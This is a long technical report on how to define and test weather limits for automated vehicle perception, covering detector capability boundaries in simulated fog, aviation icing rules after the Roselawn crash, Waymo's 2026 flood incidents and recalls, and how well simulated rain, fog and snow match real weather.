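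A testable limit specifies a quantity, a threshold, an instrument, a place and a period. For example, an operator could enforce a rule that no trip may start if average visibility over the past two minutes is below 500 metres at any measuring point within two kilometres of the route, and an inspector could check the logs afterwards. The developer must still justify the 500 metres, which requires knowing the visibility below which the vehicle's performance becomes unacceptable.

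### Measuring where a detector stops being good enough

*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) proposes ALONSO, a method that searches for a detector's capability boundary with as few tests as possible. This boundary separates the conditions in which the detector meets a stated requirement from those in which it does not.

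Software added fog, darkness, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground to the 7,481 labelled training images in the clear-weather KITTI dataset. Each effect had nine levels from 0 to 1, and an image could combine up to three effects, but never rain with falling snow. This gave 4,201 distinct weather settings. Because the streets and cars stayed the same, the images allow a comparison of weather alone, which would not be possible on real roads.

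The researchers ran three general-purpose detectors on the edited images and scored each with F1, a measure that combines missed vehicles and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of vehicles found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of vehicles missed. The requirement was an F1 of at least 0.65, which all three detectors met on the unedited images.

| Detector | F1 in clear weather | Settings that met the requirement, of 4,201 | F1 in fog 0.5 with low light 1.0 |
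|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 3,007 | 0.643 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 2,266 | 0.663 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 489 | 0.667 |

The ranking reverses in the last column, a mixture of fog and darkness, where the best detector in clear weather was the only one to fail. Across all the settings, the three detectors' pass-or-fail results differed in 62.5% of cases. When Li and colleagues used one detector's boundary to predict another's results, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 0.95% when each detector had its own boundary. An ODD with one fog limit for "the camera system" would therefore need rechecking after every change of network.

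#### How the search works

Testing three weather effects at nine levels each, in every combination, takes 729 runs per detector. ALONSO begins with a few runs and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score at each untested setting and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then picks the test likely to settle whether the detector passes or fails at the most settings in the grid, updates the model and repeats. The search stops when no more than a tenth of the settings remain in doubt after each of three successive updates.

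In one example, ALONSO tested YOLO11s in fog and low light. After seven tests, the model estimated an F1 of 0.658 at fog 0.5 and low light 0.875, with a standard deviation of 0.078, which meant a 54% chance of passing. ALONSO ran that test and got 0.643, a failure. A later test at fog 0.375 gave 0.668, a pass. Interpolating between the two results puts the boundary at a fog level of 0.465.

The fog level of 0.465 can be converted into a weather limit. In the simulated fog, the share of light that gets through falls as exp(−0.06*sd*), where *s* is the fog level and *d* is the distance in metres. The extinction coefficient is therefore 0.028 per metre, which means a visibility of about 140 metres. The limit for this level of darkness can then be a visibility of at least 140 metres, which can be checked with an instrument. The rain and snow levels would need similar conversions into physical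 units before an operator could enforce them.

With three effects, the search needed an average of 69.3 of the 729 tests. In 188 of 190 runs, it marked at most 5% of the failures as passes and at most 5% of the passes as failures. In the other two runs, Faster R-CNN failed in only six or thirteen settings, and the search missed one of them. Small pockets of failure, which safety engineers most want to find, are the hardest to find this way.

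#### What the boundaries can support

The threshold of 0.65 suited the experiment but would be far too lenient for braking, because a detector that found 49 of 100 vehicles and raised no false alarms would pass. A manufacturer would have to base its requirement on stopping distances and the consequences of a miss, which would move the boundary.

A boundary averaged over thousands of images can also be wrong for a particular street. Li and colleagues predicted boundaries for single images held out from 40 drives, using similar images from the same drive. Without any tests on the new image, 77.8% of the predictions were correct, and four tests raised this to 82%. Even with four tests, the method wrongly accepted 16% of the conditions in which the detector failed.

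Image-editing software produced all the weather. The software did not add ice to the lens, spray to the windscreen or snow to the parked cars, and it did not change road grip. Li and colleagues leave open whether the boundaries hold for natural weather on a new route. For now, the method is better suited to finding labels that are too vague than to setting the final numerical limit.

### How aviation added a missing kind of ice

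Aircraft certification has used numerical weather limits for decades. In the 1940s, the US aeronautics agency NACA flew research aircraft through icing clouds to measure the conditions that ice protection would have to withstand. The results became the icing envelopes in Appendix C of the US airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes. These envelopes turned out to have a gap.

Appendix C describes icing by air temperature, the mass of liquid water per cubic metre of air and the average droplet diameter. For widespread layer cloud, it covers average diameters from 15 to 40 micrometres and uses a standard distance of about 32 kilometres. For shorter and more intense encounters in cumulus cloud, it covers average diameters up to 50 micrometres and uses a distance of about 5 kilometres. The permitted values depend on one another. In layer cloud at 0 °C, for example, the envelope includes about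 0.8 grams of water per cubic metre at an average diameter of 15 micrometres, but less than 0.2 grams at 40 micrometres. In the terms of ISO 34503, Appendix C has attributes, ranges and combinations.

#### Roselawn

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184, an ATR 72 turboprop bound for Chicago, circled at about 10,000 feet for more than half an hour while it waited to land. The ATR 72 was certified for flight in Appendix C icing, but this one was flying in freezing drizzle and rain with some drops as large as 2 millimetres across, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). That is 40 times the largest average droplet diameter in Appendix C.

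The aircraft removed ice with inflatable rubber boots along the front edges of its wings. Small droplets freeze on or near those edges, where the boots can break the ice off. Large drops strike farther back, and some of the water flows back further before it freezes. A ridge of ice built up behind the boots, in front of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft. The autopilot held the wings level, which hid the growing problem. When the crew retracted the flaps during a descent, the angle of the wings to the airflow increased, the flow separated behind the ridge and the ailerons deflected by themselves. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled out of control. It crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board.

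The gap in the envelope only partly explains the accident. Earlier ATR aircraft had lost roll control in freezing precipitation, and the NTSB criticised the manufacturer for telling operators too little about those incidents, and the French and US authorities for their oversight. French investigators put more weight on the crew's decision to stay in the icing with the flaps extended. The NTSB and the French investigators agreed that the aircraft had been in conditions outside its certification envelope, and the crew had no instrument that could detect this.

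#### Measuring large drops

Within two months, investigators flew an ATR 72 behind a US Air Force tanker that sprayed it with water drops, and reproduced a ridge of ice behind the boots. In 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered crews of aircraft with similar boots and unpowered ailerons to watch for visible signs of severe icing, such as ice in unusual places, and to leave the icing conditions at once. This gave pilots a limit they could observe long before anyone could define the new condition in numbers.

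Defining it required flights through natural freezing drizzle and rain. From 1995, Canadian and US teams sent instrumented aircraft into winter storms over Newfoundland, the Great Lakes and other areas. Forecasters had to find suitable clouds, and the aircraft had to fly through them safely. The instruments had to measure drops from a few micrometres to a few millimetres across and distinguish them from ice crystals. The Canadian researchers Stewart Cober and George Isaac combined data from 134 flights in six campaigns across three regions of North America.

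Their data also exposed a weakness in the old description. A cloud can have an average droplet size below 40 micrometres and still contain some drops ten times as large, so by the average alone it looks like ordinary icing. The new rules therefore divide both freezing drizzle (drops up to 500 micrometres) and freezing rain (larger drops) into cases with a median drop size below and above 40 micrometres, and give a size distribution for each case. The DLR table has a distribution column for the same reason.

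The FAA published these conditions as Appendix O in November 2014, twenty years after the crash. The associated rule applies to new designs that weigh less than 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) at take-off or have controls that air pressure can move. Manufacturers can certify an aircraft for all, part, or none of Appendix O. If they choose part or none, they must provide a way to detect when the aircraft has gone beyond its limits and show that it can fly safely while it leaves all icing conditions.

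Characterising and regulating this one icing condition took purpose-built instruments, dozens of difficult flights, years of negotiation over the rule, and better icing tunnels and computer models for testing against it. Aviation had a head start because its icing envelope already included drop size, though over too narrow a range. Engineers have not yet agreed which quantities should define the envelope for a camera in wildfire smoke or a lidar in freezing rain.

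### From a written limit to a car that stops

Operators enforce a weather limit in several steps. Forecasts give them hours or days of notice, and official alerts warn of danger that is close or already present. Operators then use a dispatch rule to decide which vehicles may go where. On-board detection, which may include statistical detectors of unfamiliar inputs, has to catch whatever the earlier steps missed. Finally, the vehicle needs a way to leave the bad weather or reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at a safe place beside the road.

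Timing connects these steps. Let *t*_warn be the interval between the warning and the arrival of the hazard, *t*_decide the time the operator takes to act, and *t*_clear the time the last vehicle needs to reach safety. External warnings are enough only if

*t*_warn ≥ *t*_decide + *t*_clear

If an operator needs 5 minutes to decide and lets cars finish trips of up to 20 minutes, it needs 25 minutes of warning. If the cars can instead reach a safe stopping place within 3 minutes, it needs 8 minutes. Without enough warning, safety depends on the cars' own sensors and how the cars respond to them.

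The floods of 2026 tested each of these steps at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* describes earlier floods in Phoenix in which Waymo cars got stuck with passengers aboard, though nobody was hurt. After one of these, a September storm, the company paused its service there for three days.

#### San Antonio: the car detected the water and drove on

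In early April 2026, high water trapped an unoccupied Waymo car at a junction in San Antonio, Texas. On the night of 20 April, another empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour (64 km/h), and the flood carried it into a creek. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed.

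The car's sensors had therefore done part of their job, and the failure was in the response. Deciding when to stop is difficult because cars drive through shallow puddles all the time, and muddy water hides its depth. A car that stopped for every puddle would be useless in rain, and perhaps a hazard to the traffic behind it. But driving into deep water is much more dangerous than stopping unnecessarily. The US National Weather Service warns that a foot (30 centimetres) of fast-moving water can carry away most cars.

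Waymo restricted its operations the same day. Its safety board reviewed the evidence on 24 April and decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems. The stated defect was that on higher-speed roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a potentially impassable flooded lane.

As an interim remedy under the recall, Waymo narrowed the scope in which its software could operate, without returning cars to a workshop. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. All the affected cars had the restriction by 20 April. In ODD terms, Waymo had added an excluded row to the table. The interim measure did not change how a car responded to water if it encountered any.

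#### Atlanta: the flood came before the alert

In mid-May, Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that Waymo expected to carry passengers in San Antonio again within days. On 20 May, more than 2 inches (50 millimetres) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street and got stuck. The company recovered the car and told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others (*Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause*, 2026).

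Waymo monitors flood alerts from the National Weather Service and uses them to plan its response. Claims Journal reported that the car reached the flooded road before the service had issued any alerts. In the inequality above, *t*_warn was zero or negative, so if the company had relied on those alerts alone, neither a faster decision nor a shorter trip would have helped.

Official weather data are also too coarse for a street-level limit. When Waymo (2022) introduced its own weather map, it noted that stations are typically at airports, and that one in the hills above Silicon Valley is higher than most of the clouds it might be expected to report. Flooding is even more local than fog, because it depends on drains, slopes and underpasses as much as on rainfall.

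On 21 May, Waymo announced that it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio was already closed, so five cities were without service, according to *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* in Transport Topics. Waymo's existing restrictions had not kept a car out of the water on a street in Midtown Atlanta. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* called this the failure of a "software patch", but the recall filing describes only a set of restrictions for higher-speed roads, and the Midtown street may not have been one.

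Service resumed in Atlanta after about a week, but passengers in San Antonio waited until September. By then Waymo had sped up its weather alerts and updated the software that detects floodwater and reroutes the car, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

#### San Francisco: a storm that everyone expected

In December 2025, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after an official flash flood warning, as KTVU reported in *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. It had more notice of the storm on 18 November 2026. It tracked the storm's approach and reduced its fleet in advance, but kept some cars running. The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, reports that one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere in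 the city. Waymo stopped the service at about 11 a.m.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) attributes traffic jams to several cars that could not get through flooded streets. If those cars stopped because they had detected water, they did better than the car in San Antonio. They still lacked a good fallback, since a car stopped in a junction can delay fire engines as well as commuters.

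Five days later, Waymo closed its Bay Area service on the forecast alone, starting at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November. It cited a severe storm forecast, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories. The tides would not peak until Tuesday and Wednesday, as ABC News reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). This kind of limit is the easiest to enforce because forecasters can predict a large Pacific storm or a high tide days ahead, but they can't predict that early which Atlanta street a thunderstorm will flood.

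#### Whether Waymo filed a final remedy

Waymo's recall report of May said that a final remedy was still in development. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, replied on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), which marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report describing one. No amended report appears to be public as of early December 2026. The interim restriction is therefore still the only recall measure on the public record, although Waymo has since updated its flood software. Without an amended report, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo considers those updates the final remedy or what tests support them.

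A filed remedy opens a company's claim to scrutiny, but it does not prove that the problem is gone. In another recall, Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed freeway construction zones in April and May, and then changed the software. Its filing of 2 July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them and lower speeds near them. All the driverless cars had the update by 29 June. However, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles in November after robotaxis had again entered closed freeway lanes.

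### Restriction and its limits

There is a good case for restricting operations first. Waymo could narrow the limits of its whole fleet within a day, while the freeway software took about six weeks from the May incidents to reach every car. A company can also restrict operations without making any claim about how well a network performs in conditions its developers have barely tested. The FAA took a similar approach in 1996 when it told pilots to leave severe icing, and it kept avoidance as an option in Appendix O. For a robotaxi company, cancelling trips on a day when the city is asking people to stay at home is a minor loss compared with the death of a passenger by drowning.

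The Next Web objects that floods "are not edge cases. They are weather", and that a service that closes whenever it rains hard in Atlanta or San Antonio has not earned its planned expansion. This complaint is mainly about usefulness. A company may reasonably offer a safe service that is often unavailable, as ferries and small airports do, provided it warns its customers.

The more serious objection is that weather can change during a trip. A dispatch rule controls only where a journey starts, based on what is known at that moment. Rain can later flood an underpass, smoke can blow across a motorway when the wind turns, and a wet bridge can freeze while the road on either side stays clear. The vehicle is then in a condition that its ODD excludes and that its developers may therefore have left out of the training data and tests. It has to recognise the condition and get out of it using the same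 sensors and brakes that the condition impairs.

Excluding a weather condition therefore reduces the amount of testing in bad weather but does not eliminate it. Under Appendix O, a manufacturer that does not seek approval for flight in freezing rain must still show that its aircraft can detect freezing rain and fly safely until it has left it. A comparable rule for the pedestrian-braking car would let its makers exclude heavy snow if they showed what the car does in the first few minutes after the snow begins.

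## Reproducing bad weather with simulators, test chambers and generated images

A team that wants to show what its car does in the first minutes of a snowstorm might see only a few storms a year, no two alike, so engineers also produce bad weather on demand. They calculate what a sensor would record in a virtual world, add weather to recordings from clear days, have a neural network generate whole scenes, or spray real hardware with water indoors. A test in artificial weather is useful evidence only if the system behaves much as it would in real weather. The difference between the two is called the simulation gap.

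### Calculating what a sensor would record

A physics-based sensor simulator combines a virtual scene, which specifies the shapes and materials of roads, cars and people, with a description of the weather and a model of the sensor. For rain, the description includes the sizes, shapes and density of the drops. The software follows light through the scene, calculates how the drops scatter it, and passes the result through models of the lens, the image chip and the camera's processing. The output is an image or a point cloud in which every object has an exact label, because the software put it there.

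*Rainmakers for Autonomous Driving*, a trade-magazine article (Wong, 2022), describes products of this kind from Ansys and Nvidia. Ansys uses fluid dynamics to calculate the spray behind a vehicle, because spray makes the vehicle appear larger in lidar data. Nvidia starts with wet road surfaces and puddle reflections. Both descriptions come from the vendors, though Nvidia's manager cautioned that synthetic data adds to real data and cannot replace it.

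Jeremy Bos, who later co-wrote the study of lidar in heavy snow, told Wong that developers may ignore ambient light or make the weather uniform to keep the calculation manageable, although real snowfall is patchy and blowing snow forms moving structures. Bos considers such shortcuts good enough for most purposes, but warned that "the second you start making assumptions and approximations, you've lost something". A simulator tuned to winter in Michigan may also be wrong for Lake Tahoe. Because manufacturers keep changing their sensors, somebody has to keep updating the models of how those sensors degrade.

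*FogDrive* (2026), a dataset made with the driving simulator CARLA, simulates fog at three calibrated densities for cameras and lidar but leaves the radar data unchanged. Leaving radar unchanged is reasonable for fog but would be wrong for wet snow on a radar's cover. The first release has no labels for pedestrians or two-wheelers. Its developers advise users to check any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

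### Adding weather to clear recordings

Starting from a recording avoids part of the problem, because the streets, the traffic and the sensor's ordinary noise are all real. The method of Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, adds rain, snow or fog to a lidar scan one point at a time. It needs the scan, a rain rate and a few figures from the lidar's data sheet, such as its maximum range *R*_max. From the rain rate it works out how many drops of each size the air contains, and from those the extinction coefficient *β*. A target at distance *R* that reflects a share *ρ* of the light then returns a power, in arbitrary units, of

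*P* = *ρ* exp(−2*βR*) / *R*²

The lidar can detect the target only if *P* is at least 0.9/*R*_max², which is what a target reflecting 90% of the light would return from the maximum range in clear air.

For a lidar with a maximum range of 200 metres and a pedestrian whose dark coat reflects 10% of the light, the formula gives a detection limit of 67 metres in clear air. Heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour shortens that limit to about 57 metres, and fog with a visibility of 100 metres shortens it to about 25 metres.

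LISA then places large drops at random inside each laser beam. If the brightest drop returns more power than the target, LISA moves the point to the drop, which creates an echo in mid-air. If neither returns enough power, it deletes the point. Otherwise it keeps the point, dims it and adds a small random error to the distance.

The method treats all particles as spheres, which suits raindrops better than snowflakes, and ignores cases where several drops together return more light than the target. It changes only the points already in the scan, so it doesn't simulate buildup on the lidar's window. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) also simulates wet ground, which often accompanies snowfall.

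Simulators can also contain plain mistakes. Kilic and colleagues point out that some earlier fog models added the amplifier's gain to the signal instead of multiplying the signal by it. With those models, a lidar could "detect" a target that returned no light.

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) presents Clear2Fog, software that adds matching fog to camera images and lidar scans. The user chooses a visibility, which the software converts into *β*. A neural network estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and the software uses this distance to adjust the pixel's brightness with the same formula as for smoke. If the network misjudges the distance to an object, that object gets the wrong amount of fog. For the lidar, the software keeps the stronger of two echoes, the weakened one from the target and the one from the fog.

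A recording made on a clear day also captures that day's traffic. Mohamed and Huang note that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are out in real fog, and drivers presumably behave differently too.

Generative image editors take a photograph and a written instruction such as "add heavy rain". They can put snow on roofs and reflections on wet asphalt, which simple filters cannot, but they redraw the picture to do it. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, had four such editors and two libraries of rule-based filters add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs. Nearly all of the filters' failures were unconvincing weather. For two of the better editors, from OpenAI and Alibaba, most failures were changes to the scene itself. If an editor erases a pedestrian but the original label remains, a safety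 test will wrongly count a missed detection.

### Generating scenes with a learned world model

A world model is a neural network that has learned from video how scenes look and change, and can generate new scenes that respond to actions. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers control it with written prompts, layouts of roads and other traffic, and driving actions. They can also feed it ordinary dashcam footage. The model produces camera images and matching lidar data.

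The scene responds to driving actions, so a test can show what happens when the automated driver brakes or swerves. An edited recording allows much less of this because it contains only what the sensors recorded along the original route. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, a drive out of a raging fire, and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture.

The lidar data in such scenes is the hardest part to trust. Genie 3 learned from video, and Waymo trained it further to use what it had learned to generate output like that of Waymo's own lidars. Waymo has real scans of snowy streets to train on. The model's main selling point, however, is that it can generate scenes the company's cars have never encountered, and its lidar output for those scenes is an extrapolation. Still water, for example, can reflect a laser beam away like a mirror, so a flooded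 street may return few echoes or misleading ones. Nobody can tell from a convincing picture whether the model has simulated those echoes correctly.

The announcement contains no comparison with real weather. It also leaves out radar, which Waymo's cars use alongside cameras and lidar, and does not explain how the simulated car's tyres behave on snow or in deep water.

### Rain halls, snow chambers and icing tunnels

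Test halls expose real sensors to real water. THI, a technical university in Ingolstadt, Germany, describes a project with a rain simulator and a fog simulator, each 50 metres long. The researchers measure natural weather over a long period and use the results to set the simulators. They then expose radars, lidars and cameras to the same conditions repeatedly. They use the measurements to build models for virtual tests, and compare the models with the measurements.

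The hall is too short to test the distances that matter most on a fast road, so engineers have to extrapolate to them. With the delay and braking force of the earlier example, a car at 100 km/h needs about 57 metres to stop on a dry road, which is longer than the hall. Indoor halls also lack natural daylight and traffic that throws up spray.

These limits can carry over into simulators. According to Mohamed and Huang, one physics-based model of lidar in fog was designed to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre fog chamber. Results from a simulator built on that model may look like independent evidence even though they depend on measurements from the same chamber.

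#### Why freezing rain is hard to make

An icing wind tunnel sprays water into cold, fast-moving air upstream of a wing or propeller. When the drops reach the test object, they must be below 0 °C but still liquid, moving with the air and spread evenly. Small cloud droplets meet these conditions easily, but each condition is hard to meet with the much larger drops found in freezing rain.

By a rough calculation, a droplet 20 micrometres across cools most of the way to the surrounding air temperature in less than a hundredth of a second, while a drop 1 millimetre across takes two or three seconds. If the air moves at 50 metres per second and the nozzles are 10 metres upstream, the larger drop has only 0.2 seconds to cool. It arrives too warm and runs farther along the surface before it freezes. The ice may therefore form in the wrong place, and its position was what mattered at Roselawn.

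In the same 0.2 seconds, the large drop falls nearly 20 centimetres and the small one about 2 millimetres, so drops of different sizes separate on the way. If the nozzle releases the large drop slowly, the airflow can also tear it apart.

Mixed drop sizes are also hard to reproduce. Natural freezing rain can contain many small droplets and a few large drops, while a spray nozzle tends to produce sizes clustered around a single value. Operators can combine two sets of nozzles, but they have to get the proportions right. One 1-millimetre drop holds as much water as 125,000 droplets of 20 micrometres, so a small error in the number of large drops changes the total amount of water considerably.

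Cars need a different facility because the drops fall on them from above. A 1-millimetre drop falls at about 4 metres per second, so it would need roughly 10 metres of cold air to cool properly. A hall with a lower ceiling can still coat a camera window with ice to test whether the car detects it, but the ice may not have the same thickness or texture as ice from freezing rain.

### How to measure the simulation gap

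Engineers can measure the gap by running the same system on real and artificial versions of one condition. They need recordings in real weather of a known strength, and artificial weather of the same strength with the same kinds of objects at the same distances. If *S* is the system's score, then

gap = *S*_artificial − *S*_real

A positive gap means that the simulator makes the system look better than it is. The objects have to match, but the vehicles differ even between repeated drives along one road, as Li and colleagues note in their work on detector boundaries. A team can avoid this by keeping parked cars and mannequins in fixed positions before, during and after a storm.

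A detector can score the same in simulated snow as in real snow but miss different kinds of pedestrians. Suppose it misses 10 out of 100 in each. If the real misses are people half hidden by snowbanks and the simulated ones are people far away, fixing the simulated misses may do nothing for the real ones. The comparison should therefore cover which objects the system misses and why, as well as how many.

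#### Realistic pictures are weak evidence

Most realism checks assess how the images look. Ruck and colleagues showed the edited photographs to a jury of three AI models. The jury accepted 94.8% of the images from the best editor, Alibaba's Qwen, and 26.3% of those from the best filter library. It accepted 92.5% of Qwen's snow images and 91.7% of real snow photographs. Ruck and colleagues suggest that the editors may make the weather more obvious than it is in the real photographs, so a high score does not necessarily mean an image is accurate. The jurors' verdicts also differed. One juror, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 99.4% of the real photographs and 43.8% of the edited ones.

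Mohamed and Huang tested separately how realistic simulated fog looks to people and how useful it is for training detectors. They showed 22 people pairs of fogged images, one from Clear2Fog and one from an older dataset, Multifog KITTI. People found the Clear2Fog image more realistic in 93% of 440 judgements. The researchers also trained detectors on each kind of simulated fog and then on real fog. The difference in scores was too small to be meaningful, and Multifog KITTI had the slightly higher average. People notice a blue tint in the fog, but it may not affect a detector that relies on the outline of a car.

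#### Fog: training that helped only in simulation

The same paper contains the clearest recent test of whether artificial fog prepares a detector for real fog. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on 270,000 images from Waymo's public dataset, either clear or with added fog, and tested them on 1,140 real foggy images from the Seeing Through Fog collection. In a second experiment, they took the detectors trained with added fog, trained them further on part of that collection and tested them on another part. Scores run from 0 to 1 and average the results for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

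| First training data | Real fog, no further training | After training on real fog, default learning rate | After training on real fog, tenfold learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Waymo images | 0.0653 | – | – |
| Clear2Fog, one density | 0.0630 | 0.2450 | 0.2567 |
| Clear2Fog, mixed densities | 0.0590 | 0.2487 | 0.2610 |
| Clear KITTI images | 0.0603 | – | – |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.0597 | 0.2357 | 0.2670 |
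| No driving images before real fog | – | 0.2553 | – |

In the first column, the detectors trained on artificial fog did no better in real fog than those trained in clear weather. But on artificial fog, the clear-weather detectors' scores had dropped noticeably, while the two Clear2Fog detectors scored about 0.319 at a visibility of 150 metres. A team that tested only on artificial fog would probably have concluded that the extra training worked. The low scores have other causes besides fog, since the two collections come from different places and cameras.

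The other columns show the results when training on real fog came second. Artificial fog made the results worse at the default learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, but slightly better at ten times that rate. The largest gain, 0.0117, came from the older Multifog KITTI data, and the best gain from Clear2Fog was about half that.

Even these small gains are uncertain. The experiment tried several learning rates for the pre-trained detectors but apparently only one for the detector trained only on real fog. It also lacks a detector trained first on clear images and then on real fog, so the benefit may have come from the extra traffic images rather than the fog in them.

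#### Rain and snow: better training, doubtful testing

Other studies found clearer benefits. Kilic and colleagues retrained lidar detectors on scans with LISA's artificial weather, and average precision on real rainy scenes rose more than with earlier simulation methods. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* reports consistent gains on real snowy scenes, with no loss in clear weather. Ruck and colleagues cite work by von Bernuth and others in which synthetic snow and fog degraded detection similarly to real weather.

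A simulator that improves training can still be unsuitable for testing. Training on artificial snow may teach a detector to ignore stray points, which helps in a real storm even if the simulated storm is inaccurate in other ways. A test has to predict how well the detector will perform in a real storm, so the simulator must reproduce everything that determines that performance.

Yang and Bos point out that physics-based simulations, including the 2022 snowfall method, typically predict that detection gets steadily worse as snowfall increases. Their recordings of real snow showed the opposite, probably because of the snow on the cars. In their analysis of what determined whether a detector found a car, the number of lidar points on the car and its distance together accounted for 40 to 50% of the weight, and snowfall intensity for less than 3%. A simulator that adds falling snow but leaves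 the cars clean therefore omits a major influence on detection.

There is less evidence for the other conditions. For icing, the propeller tests described earlier are a rare direct comparison, and their results contradicted the simulations. For smoke, none of the robot trials compared a detector's errors in artificial smoke with its errors in wildfire smoke.

### How Waymo prepares for winter

Waymo combines most of these methods. In July 2025, a product director told Boston officials that the company had "not yet validated" fully driverless operation in snow (The Denver Gazette, 2025). Three months later, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) described a four-step method.

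Waymo's first step is to understand the range of winter conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout and from slush to ice. It had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Its second step is to design one system for all climates, with heated, self-cleaning sensors and software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road. When the car detects low grip, it changes its speed, acceleration and braking.

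In the third step, validation, Waymo drives on public roads in snowy cities, provokes skids on closed courses, tests hardware in a snow chamber and runs simulations all year. One simulation shows Bourbon Street in New Orleans under snow, after the city's exceptional snowfall early in 2025. In the fourth step, the company opens a service with rules about the local conditions in which its cars may operate.

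This combination is sensible because each method covers some of what the others leave out. A closed course has real ice but lacks the city traffic of a simulated Bourbon Street. Waymo has not published any figure for how well results from the different methods agree, such as how often its software misses a pedestrian in simulated snow compared with real snow of the same intensity.

Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021) describes cars fitted with mobile weather stations that measure the density of fog droplets. A year later, Waymo wrote that it has an extensive dataset for evaluating its weather simulations, because its cars collect weather data with the same sensors they drive with. This is the right kind of matched data, and publishing even a summary of the results of that evaluation would make the company's claims about simulation much easier to assess.

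*Is Waymo ready for winter?* reports that snowy conditions often make up less than 5% of Waymo's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a percent. Waymo's cars arrived in Denver in September 2025, and according to Westword the city then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. A spokesperson said that what one car learns anywhere benefits the whole fleet. Software updates do benefit the whole fleet, but they don't show how the system performs in a Denver snowstorm. Waymo has since opened driverless rides in the city, and TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* still treats Waymo's ability to handle snow as an open question.

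### Validating a simulator of rare weather

Engineers want a simulator of freezing rain because they have very few recordings of it, but they need those recordings to check the simulator. Even though fog is fairly common, the fog experiment used 270,000 images with artificial fog and set aside only about 170 real foggy images for the final comparison.

A small real sample can reveal a large simulation gap but not a moderate one. Suppose a simulator predicts that a detector will miss 5% of pedestrians in freezing rain, and the detector then misses 3 of 60 pedestrians recorded in a real storm. The observed rate matches the prediction exactly, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The range would be wider if the same patch of ice caused all three misses.

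Engineers can partly avoid the need for data from severe weather by validating the parts of a simulator separately. They can check how drops scatter light in a rain hall, the optics of an iced window in a cold chamber, and tyre grip on a frozen track. They can also validate the simulator in moderate weather and extend it to severe weather. The first approach assumes that the parts combine as the simulator predicts, and the second assumes that nothing new happens as the weather gets worse. The second assumption failed for aircraft icing once the drops were large enough.

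### Finding failures without knowing their rate

Defenders of simulation can reply that a simulator does not have to be accurate in every respect to be useful. Engineers can find a fault with just one plausible scene in which the car does something wrong, whereas to estimate how often the car will fail, they need to know how common each condition is and how likely the car is to fail in it. They can then try to reproduce the fault on a closed course or trace it in the software. If they confirm it, the fault is real even if the simulated image was unrealistic.

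The San Antonio flood illustrates this argument because the car had detected the water and driven on. Engineers could have exposed that behaviour in a simulator without a perfect image of a flood, by telling the planning software that possibly impassable water lay ahead on a 40-mile-an-hour road and checking whether the car stopped. Waymo had shown a generated flood about two months before the accident, but the recall report it filed with NHTSA does not mention simulation. It is therefore unclear whether the company had tested this situation and, if so, why the test missed the fault.

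Some of the failures found by searching will come from flaws in the artificial images, and engineers who retrain a network to fix those failures may make it worse on the road. Mohamed and Huang suspect a similar problem in their fog experiment, where detectors seemed to retain patterns learned from the artificial images after training on real ones.

Passing a simulated test is also much less informative than failing one. If a car passes 10,000 simulated snowstorms, it may be safe in snow, or the simulator may lack the effect that would have made the car fail. LISA, for example, cannot show how well a detector works when the lidar window has ice on it. To simulate freezing rain, engineers would first have to add that effect, which would require measurements of how the ice forms and what it does to the laser beam.

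## How much failure-free operation proves

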